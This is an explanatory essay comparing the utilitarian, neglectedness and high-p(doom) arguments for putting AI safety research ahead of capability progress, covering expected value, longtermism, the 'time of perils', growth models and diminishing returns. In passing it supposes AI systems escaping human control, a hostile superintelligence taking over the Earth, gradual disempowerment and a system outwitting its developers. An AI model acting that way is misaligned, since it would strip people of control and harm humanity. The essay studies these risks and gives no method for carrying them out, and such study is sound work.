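# Why some researchers put AI safety ahead of capability progress: the utilitarian, neglectedness and high-p(doom) arguments compared

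## What putting AI safety ahead of capability progress means

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that escape human control. Capability research is meant to help AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. The two compete for researchers, money and computing power, and some researchers think safety should take priority.

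These researchers give three main reasons. The utilitarian argument is that a catastrophe that ended humanity would also prevent all the good lives people might otherwise live, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth a great deal. The neglectedness argument is that society puts so little into safety that an extra researcher or dollar achieves unusually much. The third reason is a high "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Each reason can stand without the others. Someone who thinks the risk is very low may still find it worth reducing because the future could be so large, and people who care only about those alive today may still fear for them.

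Many people also favour safety work for more immediate reasons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) points to AI-assisted cyberattacks, sexual imagery of people who did not consent, and suicides involving chatbots.

### Safety research and capability research

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, distinguishes capability research, which produces more powerful models and tries out improved techniques, from safety research, which lowers the chance that the resulting models do harm. Casper and colleagues make much the same distinction, describing safety research as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful".

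On either account, capability research includes training a larger model on more data, finding an algorithm that reaches the same performance with less computation, and extending the length of the tasks that an AI agent (a system that acts towards a goal with little human oversight) can plan and finish. Safety research includes anomaly detection, which flags inputs or behaviour outside a system's normal range so that an operator can step in. It also includes mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out what a model computes internally instead of judging it by its answers alone. Much of the safety field is alignment research, which aims to get an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. One alignment proposal is debate, in which an AI system defends its answer against challenges from another system, often a copy of itself, before a human judge who could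 not have assessed the answer unaided.

Researchers disagree about how much the field of AI safety covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that it should include every project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation as well as future catastrophes. They also show that people in the field often talk as if only work on catastrophes counted. The narrower usage fits the three arguments above, which all concern very large harms, but the choice of definition affects any estimate of how much society spends on safety.

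All these definitions classify a project by its purpose, but a project can also have unintended effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general ability that are a side effect of safety work. Capability research has side effects too. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data, makes models more accurate and also helps them handle unusual inputs.

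The best-known mixed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a standard step in making chatbots. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) applied it to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. People first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those answers. People then compared several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they adjusted the language model so that its answers scored well with the second model. The result, InstructGPT, was better at doing what users asked, which is alignment in a plain sense. It was also much more useful. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a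 model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Whether InstructGPT's training with human feedback was a capability gain depends on how capability is measured. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) compares such techniques with building a bigger model. Human feedback increased how often people preferred the model's answers by more than a 130-fold increase in model size would have. But on standard language datasets, InstructGPT showed little or no improvement over GPT-3. The same ambiguity comes up in an Effective Altruism Forum exchange, *Alignment and capabilities*, where one participant observes that if "capabilities" means anything that makes an AI more useful to a customer, then alignment research is by definition part of capability research, though a very small part.

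In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such verbal arguments with measurement. They tested 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, then gave each model one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the single direction along which the models differ most. They then checked whether models with high capability scores also ranked high on tests that researchers treat as measures of safety. The correlation was 78.7 percent on MT-Bench, which grades how well a model's answers match human preferences, and 62.1 percent on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so these two alignment tests were hardly distinguishable from tests of capability. The result is evidence about the tests more than about alignment research as a whole.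 Ren and colleagues observe that if dangerous failures persist in rare cases as models grow more capable, tests of this kind do not capture them.

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers report how their method affects both a safety goal and general ability. Anomaly detection can pass this check, since some methods improve detection without making the model more accurate. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would apply the check by paying only for projects whose measured correlation with capabilities stays below a set threshold.

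### Five meanings of "prioritising safety"

People who say safety should have priority may want more spending on safety research, more people choosing careers in it, safety work done before capability work, slower capability progress, or a halt to that progress. Someone can support one of these and reject another.

Calls for more safety spending usually specify a share of resources. Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, and a 2024 call by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets. Neither would necessarily slow capability progress. In Gan's model, a company can get computing power for safety by serving its customers less, and new capabilities then arrive as originally scheduled. Progress slows if the company takes the computing power from capability research instead.

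A career choice concerns one person's effort. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to look for problems that are important, neglected and tractable, meaning that additional resources would probably bring progress. They consider what one more researcher can add, without asking other researchers to change their work. They warn against a "safety vs. capabilities" framing and would have capability researchers concentrate on the benefits of AI while safety researchers deal with the worst risks.

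Putting AI safety first is a view about the order in which safety and capability should advance. The research group Convergence Analysis quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who want progress on AI safety to outpace progress on AI capability, so that developers build safe superhuman AI before they build superhuman AI that may not be safe. Ordinary engineering offers some support for starting early. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. Adding features later costs more and is sometimes impossible.

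Safety can get ahead if safety work speeds up or if capability work is delayed, so wanting safety to come first does not determine how fast capabilities should advance. But the speed of capability progress still affects whether safety gets ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before the next replaces it. They therefore make less safety progress by the time any given level of capability arrives.

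Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, calls slowing down "capability restraint" and distinguishes it from progress on safety. A company can slow down alone, for instance by using its lead over rivals to do extra safety work, or several companies or countries can slow down together under regulation or a treaty. Carlsmith supports serious effort towards restraint, but disagrees with advocates who want the AI safety community to mostly give up technical research and campaign for restraint instead.

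A halt may be temporary or open-ended. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a global ban on advanced AI under a treaty of unlimited duration. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) rejects a permanent halt. Reasoning from the interests of people now alive, Bostrom holds that the hope of further safety progress can justify some delay, usually a modest one, in developing superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A person can therefore value safety research highly and still want superintelligence fairly soon.

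### Differential technological development

Much of the thinking about the order in which technologies should arrive goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom argued that a complete ban on a commercially valuable technology would probably fail, and that with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. People can, however, influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, this means promoting vaccines and antiviral drugs while delaying biological weapons. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Differential progress*, Bostrom offered the idea as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

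The 2002 paper lists superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, on the grounds that humanity will have to face its dangers at some point anyway and that it could help with other threats, such as weapons built with nanotechnology. Many people now use the principle as a direct argument for safety research over capability research. But two people can agree on the principle and still disagree about AI, because one sees advanced AI as mainly a source of danger and the other sees it as mainly a protection.

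*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) worked out the idea for a wider policy audience. Its model is climate change, where advancing low-emission technologies shows how timing can limit a harm. The paper distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Defensive technologies protect against a threat, as a vaccine does. Safety technologies make the risky technology itself less dangerous, and alignment research would belong here. Substitutes do the same job in a less harmful way, as a wind turbine does when it replaces a coal plant. The approach is useful only if people can tell in advance which technologies will raise the risk and can change their timing. The paper concludes that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), presents the same idea under a new name.

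RLHF shows how hard it can be to separate safety work from capability work, even within AI research. Researchers can widen the gap between protective and dangerous technologies by advancing the protective ones or restricting the dangerous ones. Convergence Analysis tentatively prefers advancing the protective ones. People generally like new technology and research funding, so restrictions are likely to meet more resistance.

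### Expected value and the three arguments

All three arguments for safety concern a harm that may never happen. The usual tool for such cases is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying $100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $10.

For safety work, let V stand for what an existential catastrophe would destroy. One more unit of safety work, say one researcher for one year, makes the catastrophe slightly less likely, and the expected value of that unit is V multiplied by the drop in probability. The drop itself depends on two things: p, the probability of catastrophe without the extra unit, and r, the fraction of that probability which the extra unit removes. Hence:

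value of one more unit of safety work = V × p × r

The utilitarian argument is about how much is at stake. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best act produces the greatest sum of wellbeing, counting everyone who will ever live, so the loss from a catastrophe includes all the generations it would prevent. Bostrom argues in *Existential Risks* that, because so much is at stake, the subject would deserve serious attention even if the probability of disaster were far below his own estimate. The high-p(doom) argument is about how likely a catastrophe is. The neglectedness argument is about how much one more researcher can add, which is usually more where few are already at work, because early work on a problem tends to make the easiest gains.

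The formula is a way to compare the arguments, and the people who make them need not accept it. For example, someone who thinks catastrophe is likely might object to a few companies imposing that risk on everyone else, regardless of the formula's result.

The three factors are also not independent. If someone believes that catastrophe is nearly certain because nobody can solve alignment in time, then p is high but r is close to zero. On that view, another safety researcher would help little, and there is more reason to ask for a halt than for a bigger research budget. Safety work that also speeds up dangerous capabilities has a smaller r, which could even be negative.

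A large product is also not enough to put safety *ahead* of capability progress. It must exceed the value of what the same researcher or dollar would achieve in capability research, which includes earlier medical and economic benefits and any increase or decrease in p from the faster progress. A slowdown or halt has a different downside, because everyone waits longer for the benefits of AI and some people will not live to see them.

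## The utilitarian argument: a vast future is at stake

The idea that extinction would be a loss of a different order from other disasters owes much to the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people, Parfit thought, see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. Parfit believed that the difference between 99 percent and 100 percent was very much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted one day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. (Five thousand years out of a billion comes to about 0.4 seconds.)

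Parfit expected both classical utilitarians and people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness to accept the conclusion. Classical utilitarians would point to the enormous reduction in the possible sum of happiness. The others, who care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, would point out that the highest achievements probably lie in future centuries. So a person can accept the conclusion without being a utilitarian, although the utilitarian version is the one people have tried to quantify.

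### Bostrom's calculation

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the best-known estimate of how many lives the future could hold. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom supposes that an advanced civilization could build computers around each star that perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ possible lives. Bostrom also gives an estimate for biological humans only, for readers who doubt that a simulated mind would count as a person. With ten billion people around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³.

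Bostrom converts both figures into losses per second of about 10²⁹ simulated lives or more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) biological ones. Dividing by the little over three billion seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10²⁸ and 3 × 10¹³, so the first published figure is about three times too high and the second is a correct lower bound. The error doesn't affect the argument, because the inputs are guesses that could be wrong by far more than a factor of three, and Bostrom says that only the hugeness of the numbers matters.

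Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space sooner, even though, on these figures, settling the supercluster one second earlier would add more than ten trillion lives. Existential risk affects whether settlement ever happens, while speed affects only when. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people could realistically cause or prevent a delay of only years or decades. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

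The paper does not show the working for that last figure, but it is easy to reconstruct. If a settled supercluster would produce the same value every year for a billion years, one extra percentage point of probability of getting there is worth one percent of a billion years, or 10 million years. If the period is several billion years, the figure rises to tens of millions, so "more than 10 million" is correct. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay loses one hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of reaching that future by more than one in a hundred million.

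The result depends on treating distant value as equal to present value. Bostrom writes that the conclusion would survive some discounting of the future, but this is true only if the discount rate is very low or falls over time. At a constant rate of one percent a year, a steady, endless stream of value is worth only about 100 times its annual value, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about one year. Economists often apply rates of several percent to climate damage. Many philosophers reply that a person's happiness does not matter less just because that person lives later.

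Bostrom sums up the utilitarian's task as "Minimize existential risk!" The 2002 paper *Existential Risks* had already proposed a similar rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. People can follow this rule by keeping good futures possible, without working out which one would be best. It applies to total utilitarians in particular, since someone who counts only people who exist anyway would have more reason to care about the speed of progress.

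### Longtermism

Later philosophers generalized this reasoning into longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, or the main one. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney cite a 2013 work by Nick Beckstead for the strong form, which holds that an action's effect on the far future is its most important feature. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) combined the argument from the size of the future with the claim that humanity is now in an unusually dangerous period.

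*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives the most exact statement of the argument. It holds that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. This is a claim about value, and the paper also defends a separate claim about what people ought to do. Neither claim depends on Bostrom's scenario of humanity colonizing superclusters. Even if humanity lasted only as long as a typical mammalian species, it would have more than 200,000 years left (Thornley, 2022, *Summary*).

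Readers can easily infer too much from strong longtermism. Even if the best use of the next million dollars is to reduce existential risk, the same may not be true of the next trillion, because the best opportunities might run out. Greaves and Tarsney distinguish a minimal longtermism, which the standard arguments support, from an expansive one that would call for far larger investments, and they leave open which is more plausible. The utilitarian argument can therefore show that AI safety work deserves more than it gets without showing that it deserves most of society's resources.

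The argument works even at a low p(doom) because it depends on how many percentage points of risk safety work removes. By Bostrom's estimate, going from 50 percent to 49 percent is worth as much as going from 2 percent to 1 percent. Someone who puts the risk from AI at only 0.1 percent, and believes a research programme could halve it, would expect the programme to remove 0.05 percentage points. By the same estimate, that is still worth a delay of 500,000 years. The reduction can't be larger than the risk itself.

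The future could also be lost without extinction. Greaves and MacAskill discuss lasting bad states that people might survive into. Ord calls one of them a "world in chains", such as a global tyranny that nobody can overthrow. AI could lead to such a state in several ways. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose control of their future step by step. Even an AI system that obeyed its owner perfectly could lead to a permanent bad state, if the owner used it to rule for ever. If such a state contained a tenth of the value that humanity could otherwise have achieved, a utilitarian would count it as nine-tenths as bad as extinction.

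The argument assumes that future lives would be good. Bostrom considers this a modest assumption, since most people think that lives today are worth living. But people with suffering-focused views give much more weight to preventing misery than to creating happiness, and a civilization that could run 10³⁸ minds could also mistreat a great many of them. On such a view, extinction need not be the worst outcome, and improving humanity's odds of survival could do harm. AI safety might still come first, but the aim would be to prevent the futures with the most suffering, for instance by making sure that powerful AI systems never carry out threats or create minds that suffer. Parfit considered a related view, on which the value of extra happiness at any one time has an upper limit but the badness of suffering has none. This view implies that if the share of wretched lives stays fixed while the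 population grows, their badness must eventually outweigh all the happiness, however small the share. Parfit rejected the view because he found this implication absurd, but someone with suffering-focused views may accept it.

### Later dangers and the "time of perils"

Bostrom's calculation assumes that once humanity survives a single danger, it will have billions of years ahead of it. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that later centuries bring their own dangers. Unusually for a critic, he grants nearly all of the utilitarian's premises, including the use of expected value and the equal importance of future people.

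Thorstad starts with a simple model that Ord had used. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same probability of extinction, p. If p is 20 percent, humanity can expect only four more centuries' worth of value. If p is 0.1 percent, it can expect nearly a thousand. Now suppose that somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction r and leaves later risks as they are. What a catastrophe this century would destroy is the expected value of the future given that humanity gets through the century, and in this model that is v/p. Putting v/p in place of V in the earlier formula gives:

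value of the reduction = V × p × r = (v/p) × p × r = v × r

If the danger persists in later centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent, and eliminating it is worth one century. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut removes more percentage points, but the future that the work would save is shorter. These effects offset each other exactly, so a higher risk doesn't strengthen the case for the work, although people who think the danger is high usually assume it does. If the work instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, a higher risk makes it less valuable. One point is worth half a century when the risk is 2 percent and a twentieth of a century when it is 20 percent.

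A century of life for the whole human population is worth a great deal, so even this model can justify a lot of safety work. But it removes the astronomical multiplier, and safety would then have to compete on ordinary terms with work on poverty or disease.

Thorstad tries several changes that might restore the multiplier. Later centuries could be worth more because more people live in them and live better. If their value grows with the square of time, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present-day centuries, while the same cut to a 0.2 percent risk is worth almost 50,000. Growth therefore strengthens the case for reducing risk far more for people who think the risk is low than for people who think it is high. Work done today might also lower the risk in every future century, but if that risk is 20 percent, a permanent cut of a tenth is still worth only five-ninths of a century.

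The change that does help is adding the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Ord and others hold in some form. On this hypothesis, risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The table shows the value, measured in present-day centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20 percent per century during the perilous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Period lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
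|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

So the perilous period has to be short and the safety afterwards nearly complete. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20 percent chance of dying each day this weekend with one who faces that chance every day this year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

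Thorstad thinks the usual reasons to expect such a fall in risk are weak. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united. But several countries already hold at least 5 percent of the world's population, so merging all countries into a single actor would multiply the number of people each of their governments answers for by at most twenty. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but would do little against a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth. Growing wealth might lead societies to spend more on safety, and Thorstad treats this as one of the best arguments but still doubts it.

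Thorstad sets aside the reason that matters most here, which is that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single body able to manage every other risk. If so, getting through the arrival of superintelligence safely could reduce all the other dangers, whereas surviving an asteroid or a pandemic leaves them in place. Work on AI safety would then belong in the bottom left of the table. This is a serious reply, but it requires a lot. The AI must be both aligned and strong enough to prevent wars and plagues, and whoever controls it must not use it to create Ord's "world in chains".

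The utilitarian argument does not require certainty about this. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance to the most favourable case in the table, and otherwise expects risk to stay at 20 percent for ever, should value the reduction at about 16 centuries. With a 1 percent chance, the value is still about 1.7 centuries. Thorstad's objection therefore greatly lowers the value of safety work for most people, but reduces it to the simple model's tenth of a century only for those who rule out a lasting fall in risk. Humanity's chance of lasting a very long time also depends on how low the risk eventually falls. *Three Mistakes in "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk"*, a reply to another of Thorstad's papers, calculates that even a risk of 0.001 percent per thousand years would leave humanity only about a 0.005 percent chance of lasting a billion years.

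### Predicting the far future, and betting on tiny probabilities

A second objection is that people may be unable to predict the far effects of their actions well enough for those effects to count. Christian Tarsney examines this objection in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023). Human societies may be chaotic, so that tiny unknown details decide how things turn out, and history offers few examples of people correctly predicting the results of a choice even a few centuries ahead.

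Tarsney models the difficulty by assuming that an action makes a good state of the world, such as the survival of civilization, more likely, but that in each later year an unrelated event may cancel the difference. For example, humanity might die out anyway from another cause. The effect lasts a hundred years on average if the yearly chance of cancellation is one percent, and a million years if it is one in a million. The value of the action depends heavily on this rate, which nobody knows.

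Preventing extinction holds up better under this test than most attempts to shape the future, because extinction is permanent, while the effects of a law or a charity may disappear within a few centuries. An AI safety researcher also only has to judge whether a piece of work makes a catastrophe less likely in the next few decades, not predict what people will be doing in the year 3000. Even that judgement can be wrong, as the dispute over RLHF shows. Efforts to prevent a permanent bad state are harder to assess, because a regime or a set of values that looks permanent may turn out not to be.

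Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends mostly on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. One example is the chance that humanity will spread through the galaxies and that nothing will ever undo the effect of a choice made today.

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for a willingness to pursue the highest expected value however small the chance of success. Suppose a donor can either save a million people for certain or buy a one in 10²⁰ chance of securing Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives. The gamble has an expected value of 10¹⁸ lives, a trillion times more than the certain rescue. Someone who strictly maximises expected value must choose the gamble, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Many people take this to show that something is wrong with maximising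 expected value when probabilities are extremely small, whatever should replace it.

Defenders have two replies. First, they argue that ignoring small chances is also a mistake, one that Parfit lists among five common errors in "moral mathematics". A one-in-a-million chance of killing someone matters a great deal if a million people are exposed to it. Second, they argue that the probabilities in AI safety are not tiny. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is a few percent and the field could remove a noticeable part of it, the case for safety work doesn't depend on odds like one in 10²⁰. A single researcher's share may be very small, but so is a single vote's chance of deciding an election, and few people consider voting fanatical.

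The second reply works well for people who believe the risk is substantial, but less well for those who use the utilitarian argument because it seems to work at any p(doom). If the risk is one in a billion and a project would remove a thousandth of it, the case rests entirely on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous payoff. The argument doesn't need a high p(doom), but anyone who distrusts fanaticism will want the probability to be more than negligible.

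### When the same reasoning favours speed

A utilitarian who wants to minimise existential risk could have a reason to hurry if nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens already make waiting dangerous. Bostrom's comparison, in which a little safety outweighs millions of years of delay, seems to rule out haste, but it includes only the value lost by waiting and omits this danger.

Aschenbrenner made this case in a 2020 paper, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt it in a more general form. They begin with what they call state risk, which comes from the technologies that exist at a given time. Each level of technology carries some yearly probability of catastrophe, the hazard rate, and the total risk depends on how long people spend at each level:

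total risk = the sum, over all technology levels, of (hazard rate at that level × years spent there)

Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology without changing the hazard at that level. The yearly risk may rise sooner, but the total risk falls. Stagnation keeps the present hazard forever, which makes an eventual catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to the technology of 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and with enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in disaster.

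As people get richer, they also become willing to give up more consumption for safety, because another television or holiday means less to them and staying alive to enjoy what they have means more. Risk then rises at first and later falls, a pattern the economists call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar one that some researchers see in pollution. Growth makes people pay for safety sooner. But humanity has a chance of lasting only if the satisfaction from extra consumption falls off quickly enough, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the economic evidence supports.

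They illustrate this with a simulation in which the hazard is now 0.1 percent a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, giving humanity about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. If all technologies jumped ahead ten years together, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. By Bostrom's exchange rate, this increase is worth a delay of about seven million years, so the reduction in risk matters far more to a total utilitarian than the ten years gained.

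Much of the danger from AI, however, is what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, which comes from developing a new technology rather than living with it. An example would be training the first system that can outwit its developers. If each new step carries its own fixed risk, as in the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, going faster brings the danger forward but leaves the total risk unchanged. If going faster makes each step more dangerous, the total risk rises.

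*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, uses the growth model to argue for speeding up AI. If safe AI takes ten steps, it reasons, finishing them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to the risk. Some invented figures show how much depends on the kind of risk:

| Source of the danger | Total risk over 20 years | Total risk over 5 years |
|---|---|---|
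| 0.5% for each year that passes | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| 1% for each step, at any speed | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 1% for each step if slow, 4% if rushed | 9.6% | 33.5% |

The newsletter's conclusion follows only in the first row. The third row is at least as plausible for AI, because faster progress leaves less time for safety work on each system.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner limit their result to cases where all the technologies that affect risk speed up together, and they give an example of what can happen otherwise. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the level of technology, but safeguards that improve with calendar time divide it by (1 + t)², where t is years from now. If technology grows slowly enough, say in proportion to √(1 + t), the total risk is finite and humanity may survive indefinitely. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The example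 fits AI to the extent that safety research needs human thought, slow experiments and new institutions. It fits less well if AI systems can do much of the safety research themselves, because better capabilities would then bring better safeguards.

Wealth also helps only if governments turn it into safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who does this well, and they accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result. Thorstad thinks such a failure is likely, since each country would prefer to let others fund protection that benefits everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that if a powerful AI's values become fixed before people understand the risk, the safety spending the model predicts may never come. Using the older version of the model, Aschenbrenner found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if growth strongly raises risk and returns to research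 diminish quickly. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of that version, judged its conclusions "not very robust", largely because they depend on a single simple equation for the hazard.

Another objection, raised in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, is that AI risk is low now and may rise to a very high peak before it falls. A high peak does not overturn the result by itself. If humanity has to pass through every level of risk and the danger depends only on the time spent at each, a higher peak makes a quick crossing more valuable. The height matters if people can lower the peak before they reach it, by spending more on safety while growth continues or by delaying the most dangerous systems. According to the same discussion, most people worried about existential risk want to shift resources towards safety and are not trying to slow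 the economy.

In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually positive and may well be high. In a passage quoted in 2PML's *Strategy* (2026), they add that this rate can be finite when hurrying makes each experiment more dangerous. A government can't use either claim to decide how fast to let AI advance, because "growth" in the model means growth in technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which reviews the same models, suggests that if transformative AI might be near, even a few years in which protective technologies get ahead could be quite valuable.

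The model does change how much is lost by waiting. Suppose the simulation's 0.1 percent a year is the danger from everything other than new AI, and safe superintelligence would end that danger completely. Delaying it by ten years would then lower the chance of survival by about one percentage point. To be worthwhile on utilitarian grounds, the delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than one point, a threshold a million times higher than the one in a hundred million that follows from Bostrom's lost years alone. If superintelligence would remove only half of the other dangers, the threshold falls to half a point. Suppose also that ten more years of safety research would cut the risk from AI by a quarter. Someone who puts that risk at 10 percent would then gain 2.5 points by waiting and should wait, while someone who puts it at 1 percent would gain a quarter of a point and should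 not.

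## The neglectedness argument: society underinvests in safety

The neglectedness argument concerns r, the fraction of the risk that one more unit of safety work removes. Its proponents believe that r is unusually large for AI safety because so few people work on the problem, and that markets and governments underinvest in it for systematic reasons.

### A product of three ratios

Most versions of the argument use a framework that compares problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving devised it, and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, made it more precise. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good that one extra person does into three ratios:

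good done per extra person = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort / extra person)

These ratios are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in effort, which leaves good done per extra person. In the earlier formula, importance corresponds to V × p, and tractability times neglectedness gives r.

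The three ratios cancel only if they describe the same problem. Someone who counts only the few people working on loss of control over AI must also count only the harm from loss of control. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrow, carefully chosen problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one. This applies to AI safety because researchers disagree about what the field includes.

### Diminishing returns

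Adding one person to a field of R people increases its effort by a fraction 1/R. If a given percentage increase solves about the same amount of the problem at any size of field, the value of the next person is proportional to 1/R. Returns are then logarithmic:

benefit = k × ln(R) + constant, so the benefit of one more person ≈ k / R

Here k is a constant that depends on the problem. Each doubling of effort brings the same benefit but takes twice as many extra people as the one before.

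Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, worked out why this pattern might be common. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) argued that if nobody knows even roughly how much work a single problem needs, each doubling of effort has a similar chance of solving it. A later essay by Cotton-Barratt covers fields with many separate problems. Suppose their difficulties range from very small to very large, and the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. Researchers who start with the easy ones then get about the same benefit from each tenfold increase in difficulty, but each increase takes ten times as much work as the one before. The pattern roughly holds even if researchers know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. In one such simulation, an extra unit of effort after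 the first 1,000 brought about a quarter of the benefit of an extra unit after the first 200, compared with a fifth if returns were exactly logarithmic.

Suppose two problems are equally important, but 600 people work on one and 60,000 on the other. If each doubling of effort solves one percent of either problem, one extra person solves about 0.0024 percent of the problem in the small field and 0.000024 percent in the large one, a hundred times less. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a difference between problems only when its scoring system shows a factor of at least 100. A person's talents can matter as much as the size of the field, because the best people in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median.

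The large field has still achieved more in total. Growing from 600 people to 60,000 takes six to seven doublings, so on these assumptions the large field has solved six or seven percent more of its problem. Neglectedness is a reason to expect a lot from the next person to join a field, but it doesn't show how well the field has done so far.

Logarithmic returns are a rule of thumb that Cotton-Barratt expects to fail most often near the beginning or end of a field. Some work has no diminishing returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses the example of paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish, where each load costs about as much as the last. Other work needs a large minimum outlay. A million dollars isn't enough to vaccinate the world, and a safety experiment that requires training a very large model may be impossible on a small budget.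 In such cases the first few researchers may achieve little.

### Value at the margin

With logarithmic returns, the earlier formula becomes:

value of one more unit of safety work = V × p × k / R

The argument therefore doesn't depend on a particular p(doom). If k is the same, one more researcher adds as much value when 600 people are working on a one percent risk as when 6,000 are working on a ten percent risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can still find safety neglected, as long as they don't put the risk at zero.

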